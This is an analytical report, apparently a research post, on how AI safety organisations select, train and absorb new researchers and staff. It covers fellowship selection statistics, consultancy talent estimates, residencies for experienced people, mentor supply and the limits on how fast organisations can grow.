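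Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from cohort 6 to cohort 9. MATS infers that the quality of applicants limits the quality of fellows more than the selection method does. That may be right, but mentors probably judge fellows against what they have come to expect, in which case the ratings would stay flat even if the fellows improved.

Research careers are hard to predict in other fields too. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American students on combined medical and research degrees and found that application metrics did not predict who would end up in a research-oriented workplace after training. For one group, including the papers students had published during the doctorate did not improve the prediction.

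### The arithmetic of selection

How much a programme gains by choosing carefully depends on how hard it selects and how good its predictor is. When applicants' scores and quality follow a bell curve,

*average quality of those admitted = predictor validity × selection intensity.*

Validity is the correlation between the selection score and later performance across all applicants. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the average admitted person's score is above the average applicant's. A person one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84 per cent of applicants. A programme that takes the top 3 per cent has an intensity of 2.27. With a validity of 0.4, its fellows will perform on average 0.4 × 2.27 ≈ 0.9 standard deviations better than the average applicant would.

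A perfect predictor would give 2.27, so more than half of the apparent selectivity is lost. Under the same assumptions, only about 15 per cent of the applicants truly in the best 3 per cent would get in. The rest would miss out because an imperfect score ranked others above them. This supports the worry in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that programmes lose promising people more or less at random. The obvious remedy is to apply again, and MATS says it routinely accepts people after numerous attempts, but each attempt takes months.

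The next table shows average quality for different admission rates, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Share admitted | Intensity | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| 6% | 1.99 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 12% | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 24% | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Doubling the number of places, from 3 to 6 per cent of applicants, lowers the average quality of fellows by only 0.12 standard deviations if selection has a validity of 0.4. The extra fellows average 0.68, against 0.91 for those who would have got in anyway, and a randomly chosen extra fellow would be the better researcher of the two about 43 per cent of the time. This is a strong argument for a field short of time to add places wherever mentors are available. A better predictor would help even more, since a programme with a validity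 of 0.6 could take 12 per cent of applicants and still have better fellows than one that takes 3 per cent with a validity of 0.4.

A programme's selectivity is relative to the people who apply. If another thousand people with no chance of admission applied, the acceptance rate would fall but the fellows would be the same. Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10 (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2026), so falling acceptance rates are poor evidence of a rising standard.

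A validity of 0.4 is about what the best single hiring methods achieve. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research and found that earlier reviews had overcorrected for the problem Burt described. Most of the studies tested existing employees whom employers had hired without using the test in question, so there was little to correct. The revision lowered typical validity estimates by 0.10 to 0.20.

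Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, had the highest figure, at 0.42. The figure was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for general mental ability, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and only 0.07 for years of experience. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists these figures beside the old ones. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* notes that some psychologists think the new corrections are too small and the true values are higher.

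Validity varies a great deal between workplaces. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below 0.18 in one setting in ten. They also warn that work samples and knowledge tests suit entry-level hiring poorly when people learn the job after they start, as they do in a fellowship. Combining methods helps, with an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of up to five common methods. At that validity, a programme could accept 6 per cent of applicants and get the same average quality as it would by accepting 3 per cent at a validity of 0.4. MATS's own results, between zero and 0.5 among people it had already selected, are compatible with 0.4 but don't establish it.

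### Work trials and better ratings

The most direct way to find out whether people can do research is to let them try. A programme could give more people than it can admit a paid four-week trial on a real project, then keep the best. Evidence from ordinary hiring offers some support for this. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, estimated what the American government would lose by replacing ability tests for entry-level jobs with other selection methods. Job tryouts would lose the least, keeping about four fifths of the benefit, though Sackett and colleagues later revised validity estimates from that period downwards.

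MATS chose 126 people from 2,203 for cohort 10. With a validity of 0.4, that selection would give an average quality 0.80 standard deviations above the applicant mean. If MATS had instead invited 252 people and kept the better half after four weeks, the average would have risen to about 1.05, assuming the trial ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality among those invited. The trial would be the first month of the fellowship for those who stay, so it would add only four weeks of stipends and supervision for the 126 who leave. On a twelve-week programme, that is a third more supervision.

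The same supervision would support 42 more full fellowships, with an average quality of about 0.75. So the trial is worthwhile only if the field needs people who can soon work without much help more than it needs a larger number of people. The trial will also put off many people with a job or a family, because they would have to move for a month with an even chance of going home afterwards. Existing fellowships already serve as long work trials for employers. Anthropic sees each fellow's work for four months before it decides whom to hire, which gives it far better evidence than an interview would.

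Trials would need more reliable ratings than mentors now give, because noise in the ratings hides real differences between fellows. If half the variation in ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 shows up as 0.28, and detecting that with reasonable confidence takes about 100 fellows. MATS had 55 to 71 usable cases per cohort. In a standard evaluation, every mentor would use the same form, with a description of what each mark means, and someone who did not choose the fellow and has seen only the work would give a second rating. If several fellowships adopted the same form, they could collect enough cases in months.

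Even good ratings would cover only the people who got in. To learn about the rest, programmes could fill the last few places by lottery among applicants whom mentors consider about equally strong, then check two years later what both the winners and the losers are doing. Because the applicants are so closely matched, the lottery would hardly lower the quality of the intake, and it would give the first clean estimate of how many researchers a fellowship adds.

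## Can experienced people from other fields move in quickly?

Training programmes mostly take people early in their careers, who must learn how to do research as well as what AI safety is about. A professor or senior engineer has spent years learning to plan projects, notice when a result looks wrong and manage people. If the subject is all they have to learn, they could be useful within months. They could also become the managers and research leads that a fellowship for newcomers can't produce in that time.

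But Sackett and colleagues found that years in a job are a weak sign of ability. An experienced recruit saves time only if the new job uses what they already know.

### Which skills transfer

Engineering skills transfer most directly, because running cloud infrastructure at METR is much the same job as running it elsewhere. Security skills also seem to transfer well, since AISI has used outside specialists for its cyber ranges. Research management transfers less fully, because someone who ran a laboratory in another science would still have to learn enough machine learning to tell a slow project from a hopeless one.

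A background in mathematics suits a narrower kind of work, theoretical safety research, which relies largely on proof. Part of the job is finding the right way to state a problem. MATS says strong candidates for this work have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. It cares less about a candidate's field than about evidence that they can do hard formal work.

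Most people who move into research have to learn how companies train and test models, how those models fail, and what safety researchers have already tried. It is less clear whether they also have to relearn research taste. Anthropic argues that as models improve, AI research depends increasingly on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often excel at this already. But MATS found that people become connectors slowly, which suggests that this judgement may not transfer so easily. For example, a physicist may quickly recognise a tractable problem but not know whether solving it would make AI safer.

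### Machine learning researchers in consultancies

Hiring a consultancy could be faster than recruiting, because nobody has to change jobs. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many capable machine learning researchers work at consultancies. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, paid for the study.

Schons and colleagues screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning services. These firms had about 3.27 million employees. The median estimate was that 1,121 of those employees had the skills for technical machine learning research, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. That median is about one employee in 2,900, but it exceeds McAleese's count of everyone working in technical AI safety.

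To qualify, someone had to be able to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why training had gone wrong, and follow research papers. The definition left out people who mainly adapt existing models or keep them running, although safety organisations need some of them too.

Two reviewers labelled 585 LinkedIn CVs by hand, accepting 153 people as qualified and rejecting 432. Schons and colleagues used these CVs to measure the accuracy of three keyword searches and three language models. They combined the six results for each person in a statistical model that allowed for the language models' tendency to make the same mistakes. The statistical model identified 79 per cent of the qualified people and rejected 93 per cent of the others.

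That is good accuracy for judging one CV, but it is poor for finding a few people among millions. A test that wrongly accepts 7 per cent of unqualified people would accept more than 200,000 of these employees. The model therefore starts from an assumed share of qualified staff, which is lower in larger firms, and updates it using Bayes' theorem. For an average positive verdict,

*odds of being qualified after the verdict = odds before × 10.7.*

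In a firm with fewer than 100 employees, where the assumed share of qualified people is 10 per cent, a positive verdict raises the chance that someone is qualified to 54 per cent. In a firm with more than 10,000 employees, where the assumed share is 0.1 per cent, the same verdict raises that chance to only about 1 per cent.

| Employees in the firm | Firms | Assumed share qualified | Estimated qualified people | 80% interval |
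|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | 284 | 10% | 166 | 28 to 420 |
| 100 to 999 | 76 | 5% | 398 | 134 to 823 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 23 | 1% | 154 | 32 to 446 |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 0.1% | 401 | 57 to 1,474 |

Firms with fewer than 1,000 employees have about 1 per cent of the total workforce but half of the estimated talent, so a funder would do better to look for the right small firm than to hire a famous large one.

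The estimate for the largest firms is also the least reliable. The language models read about 250,000 profiles, at most 8 per cent of the workforce, and the biggest firms were outside that sample. For those firms, Schons and colleagues generated artificial employee records to match the number of keyword hits, then halved the result because the method had overestimated elsewhere. When they tried the same method on Anthropic, it produced a count of only nine machine learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which is far too few.

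The tests on known CVs probably make the method look better than it is. To get enough positive examples, Schons and colleagues included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and small safety organisations. The keywords drawn from these examples include "mats scholar" and "interpretability", which a good engineer at a consultancy may well not have on a CV. The 585 CVs in the test included all 421 that had supplied the keywords. The choice of keywords, together with a search that covered only English and relied on LinkedIn, could have led the study to miss many people.

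But the interval may be wider than necessary. The limits for the four groups of firms add up almost exactly to the limits for the total, as if every firm's estimate were too high or too low at the same time. A figure in the high hundreds or low thousands is plausible, but the study doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

### A three-day test

Schons and colleagues also tested whether such firms could do safety work. They approached 97 firms, 57 of them from outside the 403 consultancies, and received 20 applications. Eight firms did a paid trial in July and August 2025, equivalent to two people working full time for three days. They had to implement a method that makes a model unlearn chosen information in stages, and add it to an existing codebase for evaluating such methods.

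Two machine learning researchers marked each submission. Technical correctness counted for 40 per cent and experimental rigour for 25 per cent, and most of the remaining marks were for code quality and communication. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and received a recommendation. Two scored between 50 and 70 per cent and received a conditional recommendation, while the other three scored below 50. The firms' rates ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, though two firms did the trial for free.

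At least a few outside teams can therefore do difficult safety engineering without a training period. The number of such teams is much less certain, because five successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent, and all eight firms had volunteered and passed an earlier review. The trial also can't confirm the estimate of 1,121, because the firms' names are confidential and many candidates came from outside the 403. No researchers from universities or AI companies did the task. The only comparison was with AI agents from 2025, which all failed.

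The firms did not have to decide what was worth doing, because the task already specified the method. Schons and colleagues found that even highly competent consultancies wanted an external "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcomes and take responsibility for the research direction. In MATS's terms, the field would still have to provide a connector to direct the consultancies' iterators. If one senior researcher could direct four consultants, directing all 1,121 people would take about 280 senior researchers, roughly a third of the technical workforce on the lower estimates. Contracting is also limited because smaller firms often had no spare capacity and larger ones had minimum contract sizes.

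The trial was meant to lead to two-month safety projects, which would be a much better test of whether the arrangement works. Schons and colleagues give no results from those projects.

### Residencies for established people

In November 2026, Anthropic was taking applications for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative fields, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers, who rank well above ordinary senior engineers. Applicants need no background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly two to two and a half times the rate for Anthropic's fellows.

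Each resident has an Anthropic mentor, a computing budget and time for self-study. Anthropic wants every resident to be ready for full-time AI research by the end, at the company or elsewhere. It recruits residents for their ability to frame research agendas, yet its own researchers outline the problems they will work on. That is a sensible way to start, but it means the residents, like the consultancies, at first depend on someone else for direction.

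Anthropic has tried to recruit experienced people from other fields. Its undated advert *Resident* offered them six to twelve months of mentored research. Its fellowship initially focused on mid-career technical professionals, though it was open to others. The fellowship's published results combine people at all career stages, so they don't show whether experienced fellows got up to speed faster. Anthropic points out that many of its senior researchers started in physics, mathematics, neuroscience or software engineering, and the head of its Alignment Training team came from data science. These examples show that the move is possible, but they don't include people who tried it and failed.

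MATS has also announced a residency, with a "Bridge" track for experienced researchers from adjacent fields. MATS offers $155,000 to $285,000 and expects residents to already have a research record. It will take up to 30 people a year across all three tracks, for six months to two years. By the time someone finishes a two-year placement that starts in early 2027, Patel expects AI to have matched the best human AI researchers.

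Neither of the new residencies has results yet. Applications to Anthropic's closed on 22 November, and MATS's first residents start in early 2027. The closest evidence comes from a different Anthropic programme, which hired more than 20 scientists and engineers for a pilot earlier in 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, Anthropic now uses their datasets and tests to train Claude and evaluate its scientific work. These fellows were improving Claude's reasoning in their own fields, so they could use their expertise from the start, while residents who switch to AI safety will have more to learn.

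### An institute for mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He then announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he considered an AI laboratory the best place for that work. By September he had changed his plans. He co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of CHAI, according to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

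Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people developing the most advanced models. Filling all 30 places for half a year would provide 15 person-years of work, including the time spent learning. Jackson reports that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields.

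Tsimerman argues for recruiting mathematicians on the grounds that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and mathematicians are used to working on problems without known answers. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says the institute will teach people the existing theory and build on it. It will run seminars and working groups, like a university department, but publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long.

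Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million only 12 days after its first conversation about the institute, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The first full research semester starts in January 2027, so the institute has no research results to judge. The main doubt is whether theory can produce anything useful about very large neural networks before companies build much more powerful ones.

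Finding experienced people who want to help may be easier than finding good problems for them. When the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, ran in late 2025, its organisers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way in. AI's recent successes in mathematics have since given them another reason to change fields. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes mathematicians who fear for their jobs and ask what they should do now, while senior researchers leave for AI companies. If nobody offers these people safety work, some will probably help make AI more capable instead.

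### Does METR recruit outsiders?

METR's founder has said that only two or three of its staff worked full time in technical AI safety before they joined, and that METR tries not to take people away from other good work. A critic disagreed, saying they recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. The critic named 14 of them, including grantmakers, research fellows and former doctoral students at CHAI.

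The founder replied that most of the 14 had never held a full-time technical safety job. One had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another had been partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and several were not technical staff. Going by the founder's answers, about four people at METR, including the founder, fit the description. A second critic agreed that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but objected to counting only technical staff, considering generalists and founders more valuable than technical researchers.

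METR seems to have brought people into full-time technical safety work. But many of them had been thinking about the subject for years, and some would probably have taken another safety job if METR had not hired them. Their experience is weak evidence of how fast a complete outsider could become useful. Anthropic has drawn much more heavily on the existing field. METR's founder listed about 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on safety at other companies, universities or nonprofits, so their moves did not enlarge the field.

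### What career-changers run into

Many experienced people never get far enough to show what they can do. The fullest account comes from interviews with seven organisation leaders and recruiters and 18 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who were trying to move into AI safety. Thirteen of the 18 called it the most complicated career move they had made. Most of the 18 came from fields such as policy, law, operations and communications, so their difficulties are better evidence about generalist jobs than about research posts.

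One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process took longer than Anthropic's longest residency. Several hiring staff described screening for familiarity with the AI safety community, such as the events a person had attended or the vocabulary they used. Outsiders can't easily show this familiarity. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for the field. Rejected applicants often got no useful feedback, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it badly.

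Much of the entry-level work is also unpaid or poorly paid, so fewer people can afford to switch. Seven of the career-changers eventually felt they could not keep trying, and five put their effort into their own projects. The interviewers found many of these people through an earlier article about hiring problems, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants.

Employers have reasons to be careful. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and some applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. Another found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, but empty posts delay work that the field may have only a few years to do.

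Short paid trials would also help, because they let outsiders show their skill without knowing the field's vocabulary. Schons and colleagues could tell strong firms from weak ones after three days. One interviewee suggested copying the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Candidates took one national assessment that every federal agency recognised, then spent two paid years finding out whether the work suited them. AI safety organisations could similarly share the results of a common work trial, so that a senior engineer would not have to prove the same skill to each one.

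## What limits how many newcomers an organisation can take on?

An organisation may turn down a good candidate it can afford to hire because nobody has time to supervise them. Its absorption capacity is the number of newcomers it can take on in a given period without its work getting worse. At technical organisations, the main limit is probably experienced staff's time, though much of the evidence is self-reported by employers.

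### What employers told MATS

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS in late 2025. His main finding was that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by looking for people who can set a research agenda, work with little supervision and contribute straight away. They also trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust interviews or publications.

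This way of hiring can prolong the shortage. Most juniors become independent by working under someone's guidance, so an organisation that hires only independent people saves time this year but trains nobody to supervise next year's intake. Employers also told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Employers may therefore reject some fellows who would have needed little help.

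Some large, well-established organisations were limited by internal rules on headcount rather than by supervision. They clearly had room for more staff but were not allowed to hire them, so more mentors would not help.

Teichman summarised his impressions and did not count answers, so the study gives no figure for how many juniors one senior can supervise or how many of the 23 interviewees reported a shortage. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews covered governance. MATS also raises money to train researchers who can later mentor others, so it has an interest in the finding. Employers may find it easier to blame a lack of supervisors than to admit they don't want to train people.

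Job adverts show a similar pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four posts, were clearly open to early-career applicants, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 adverts specified a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

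The sample is small, and nearly half the posts had neither a senior title nor any sign that they were open to beginners. Some of those may have suited a recent fellow. The senior titles also include jobs such as chief of staff, so the figures are not only about researchers. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot, its figures understate how hard it is to get in, because organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them. But organisations also hire fellows they already know, and may not advertise some of those junior posts either.

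### Too few mentors, or too few good ones?

MATS had seven mentors in summer 2022 and announced 100 for summer 2026. The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, which suggests that many researchers were willing to mentor.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
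| Summer 2026 (announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Many more people wanted to mentor than MATS could use. For summer 2025, MATS received 115 applications from prospective mentors, about twice the number it took on. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 researchers applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to have 80 places. One reader was surprised, having assumed that senior researchers were too busy to be persuaded to mentor.

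Good mentors may be harder to find. For that cohort, 12 advisers from nonprofits, company safety teams, think tanks and funders rated the people who applied to be mentors. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and took some with scores between 5 and 7 to cover a wider range of research. But it chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so the rejections don't show how many applicants would have been poor mentors. The share of prospective mentors MATS accepts has fallen from 100 per cent in summer 2022 to 27 per cent for winter 2026. As with fellows, this may simply mean that more people applied.

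The falling ratio also overstates how much supervision is available. Some projects have a primary mentor and several co-mentors, so the 100 names include people who play only a small part in a project. Others do far more than average. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years.

None of this refutes Teichman's finding, because mentoring a fellow takes much less time and money than employing a junior. MATS pays the stipend and provides research managers to help. Mentors commit to at least an hour a week per fellow, which for 120 fellows over 12 weeks comes to at least 1,440 hours of meetings, about four fifths of one person's working year. At three hours a week, the total would still be less than two and a half person-years, spread over 100 mentors. Reading drafts and checking code takes extra time, but an employer has to do that too, all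 year round, while paying a salary and taking responsibility for the results.

A lack of jobs after the fellowship could also hold the field back. Most MATS fellows find work in AI safety, but MATS says over 80 per cent of its fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months. An extension gives fellows more training and delays when an employer has to make room for them. Fellows from less well-known programmes probably find it harder to get a job.

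Permanent jobs with enough supervision seem to be scarcer than mentors. Many researchers will guide a newcomer for three months if someone else pays, but far fewer organisations can fund and supervise one for years.

### How fast could the number of supervisors grow?

Senior researchers can train juniors who later become supervisors themselves. In a simple model, each senior trains *m* juniors at a time, and the training takes *D* years. A fraction *p* of the juniors become seniors, and a fraction *a* of the existing seniors leave each year. For every senior at the start, there are 1 + *mp* − *aD* seniors after *D* years, so

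*yearly growth = (1 + mp − aD)^(1/D) − 1.*

Suppose 100 seniors each train two juniors for three years, half the juniors become seniors, and 5 per cent of the original seniors leave each year. The field gains 100 seniors and loses 15, which leaves 185, so it grows by about 23 per cent a year. If training took 18 months, there would be about 371 seniors after three years, and growth would be about 55 per cent a year.

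All these inputs are invented, and other equally plausible ones would give very different growth rates. The technical field's apparent growth of 20 to 25 per cent a year is therefore not evidence for the model. The model is more useful for comparing the effects of different changes.

| Change to the first example | Seniors after three years, from 100 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 23% |
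| Each senior trains four juniors | 285 | 42% |
| Each senior trains four, but only a quarter become seniors | 185 | 23% |
| Three quarters of juniors become seniors | 235 | 33% |
| 10 per cent of seniors leave each year | 170 | 19% |
| Training takes 18 months | 371 | 55% |

Taking on more juniors helps only if enough of them still become good supervisors. If doubling the number of juniors halves the share who succeed, the field does twice the training for the same number of seniors. Employers described this danger to Teichman. Keeping existing seniors also matters, since doubling the rate at which they leave means the field has 15 fewer after three years.

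The model leaves out experienced people who arrive from other fields, and it assumes that every junior has a salary and every new senior has a job. Its most doubtful assumption is that someone who trained for 18 months can supervise as well as someone who trained for three years.

### The costs of growing quickly

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and added programmers when the work fell behind. He later decided that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he drew the general lesson known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people whose work is already late. Everyone also has more colleagues to coordinate with. If each of *n* people has to talk to all the others, the number of communication channels is

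*n(n − 1)/2.*

A team of five has 10 channels of communication between pairs of members, a team of ten has 45 and a team of twenty has 190. Organisations avoid much of this growth by splitting into groups. Four groups of five have 46 channels if only the group leaders talk to one another across groups, but the organisation then needs four people who can lead a group.

Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification", and the best evidence supports a weaker version. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined 201 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. It measured output by how much code a team changed per member in each 42-week period. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team's size was associated with 22 to 30 per cent less output per member, so twice as many people would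 still produce 40 to 56 per cent more in total. The study therefore supports diminishing returns, but not the claim that extra people make a team slower overall. It also did not single out late projects.

Gote and colleagues also found lower productivity in teams whose members spent more of their time editing one another's code. That is only a correlation, but it suggests giving newcomers their own piece of work, as fellowships do.

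Other researchers disagree even about whether output per person rises or falls as teams grow. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that it rises in open-source teams. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues that found the same for projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Most AI safety organisations are that small. Gote and colleagues reply that poor sampling and missing variables can make output per person appear to rise with team size when it doesn't.

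Results of this kind also depend on the software that extracts the data. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software development with four different tools. Two of the conclusions held up with every tool, but the third did not. In any case, the amount of code is a poor measure of safety research, where an important experiment may need only a short program. Brooks's law matters most when many people share one urgent project, such as METR's new set of test tasks. It is a weaker argument against starting ten separate projects, provided each has someone to lead it.

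In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that managers work well together because they know the firm and each other, and that a firm can't hire this knowledge from outside. New managers acquire it by working with the existing ones, who then have less time to plan further growth. This limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can eventually become. If she was right, a firm that has just expanded quickly will slow down while its new managers settle in, and can then speed up again.

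Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues tested this on Swedish firms in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (2011). Firms that had recently grown from within found it harder to keep growing that way, as Penrose predicted. But acquiring other firms made it easier to grow from within later. A team that already works well together brings its own managers, so a safety organisation might grow faster by taking on a whole research group than by hiring the same number of people individually.

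There is little sign that growth has lowered MATS's standards. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the share of mentor ratings averaging at least 8 out of 10 rose from 22 per cent in cohort 6 to 40 per cent in cohort 9, though mentors may have become more generous. MATS also gets most of its supervisors from other organisations, which an ordinary employer can't do.

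Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued more broadly in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989) that a firm can't simply buy some of its most valuable assets, such as expertise and reputation, and has to build them up over time. Doing this in half the time usually costs more than twice as much per year. Dierickx and Cool called this "time compression diseconomies", and gave the example of a business student who learns less in one year than in two, even if everything except time is doubled. Similarly, a junior researcher develops judgement partly by seeing which projects work out, and adding a second mentor won't make those results arrive sooner.

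*Pace, Rhythm, and Scope* (Vermeulen and Barkema, 2002) similarly found that Dutch companies that expanded abroad faster made less profit from their foreign subsidiaries. But opening subsidiaries is very different from training researchers, and much of the time it takes to enter AI safety is not spent learning. An eight-month hiring process or a long wait between fellowships could be much shorter without making anyone a worse researcher.

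Hurried training can also be worthwhile even if it is less effective. In the supervision model, the number of supervisors grows by 23 per cent a year if training takes three years and half the juniors become seniors. If training takes 18 months, only about 22 per cent of juniors need to succeed for the same growth, so rushing would slow growth only if it more than halved the success rate. Rushing would still disappoint many more juniors, and someone would have to pay for their training.

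### Research managers and operations staff

Senior staff can also supervise more newcomers if research managers take on part of the job. A research manager can follow a project's progress and help when it gets stuck, while the mentor concentrates on the science. In a typical contract described in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, one research manager supports five groups, each with a mentor and three or four newcomers, for a total of 15 to 20 newcomers at a time. At three cohorts a year, about 35 to 55 managers could support all of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026.

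Research management helps mentors, but perhaps not enough for them to take on many more people. In a survey of its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS found that the median mentor got 10 per cent more done because of research management and valued it at $3,000. A manager who runs a whole team may make a larger difference. By one MATS estimate, such a manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output. This estimate is rough, and it applies only if the organisation can also find the iterators.

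Good research managers are hard to find. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) explains that the job takes management experience and some knowledge of safety research, and that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. But managers don't have to be great researchers, and project managers or executive coaches can do the job well. 80,000 Hours also sees a need for executives who have managed and expanded teams of 30 or more.

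Its account is based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, although it says that other leaders agree. The argument for contract research management also relies on Kidd's view, so the two are not independent evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, reported the same problem. In its April 2024 update, quoted in a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the team described managers as its most important hire and said it expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth.

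Research managers need supervisors too. According to MATS's *Research Manager* advert, a senior research manager leads one to four others. Many organisations also promote researchers into management. But some researchers take on management because nobody else is available. They then have less time for research, even if they are good at it, and may manage poorly.

A shortage of senior operations staff slows hiring in a similar way. If ten senior researchers each spend one day a week on recruitment, contracts and office problems, the organisation loses two full-time researchers' worth of work. That time would be enough to supervise 20 newcomers, if each takes up a tenth of an experienced colleague's time. An organisation in this position should probably hire a head of operations before another researcher.

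Few programmes prepare people for non-research jobs in AI safety. The organisers of a new residency for generalists counted about seven non-research fellowships, with around 300 fellows in 2026, and more than 20 research fellowships, with up to 2,500. They also estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research. That ratio is similar, so the fellowship numbers alone don't prove a shortage.

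The number of suitable applicants is better evidence. The organisers say research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, so the count depends on how strict the employer is. One hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* regularly saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to go further. A leader at a small research organisation said operations hiring was not one of its main problems, as it had recently filled a post through a referral.

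People also disagree about how quickly outsiders could fill these jobs. Several people at AI safety organisations told interviewers that a capable senior professional can learn enough about the field within weeks to do most generalist jobs. A reader of *AI safety is maturing* doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring, which the reader thought nobody provided. If the reader is right, hiring generalists will at first take up more of the time it is meant to save.

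Better records would make either kind of newcomer easier to absorb. One person joined a six-year-old organisation that had never written down how it made decisions, and had to reconstruct the history by asking a chain of former staff. Written procedures and a record of past decisions would let newcomers find many answers without interrupting a senior colleague, and an organisation can start keeping them before it hires anyone.

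## Why has money grown faster than staff?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Reaching $1 billion would mean its annual commitments had risen about sixfold in two years. At 20 to 25 per cent a year, the technical workforce would have grown by only about half in that time.

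The money could pay for far more people than the field has. If one person's salary, benefits and office cost $500,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 people for a year, more than twice the technical workforce that McAleese's count implies.

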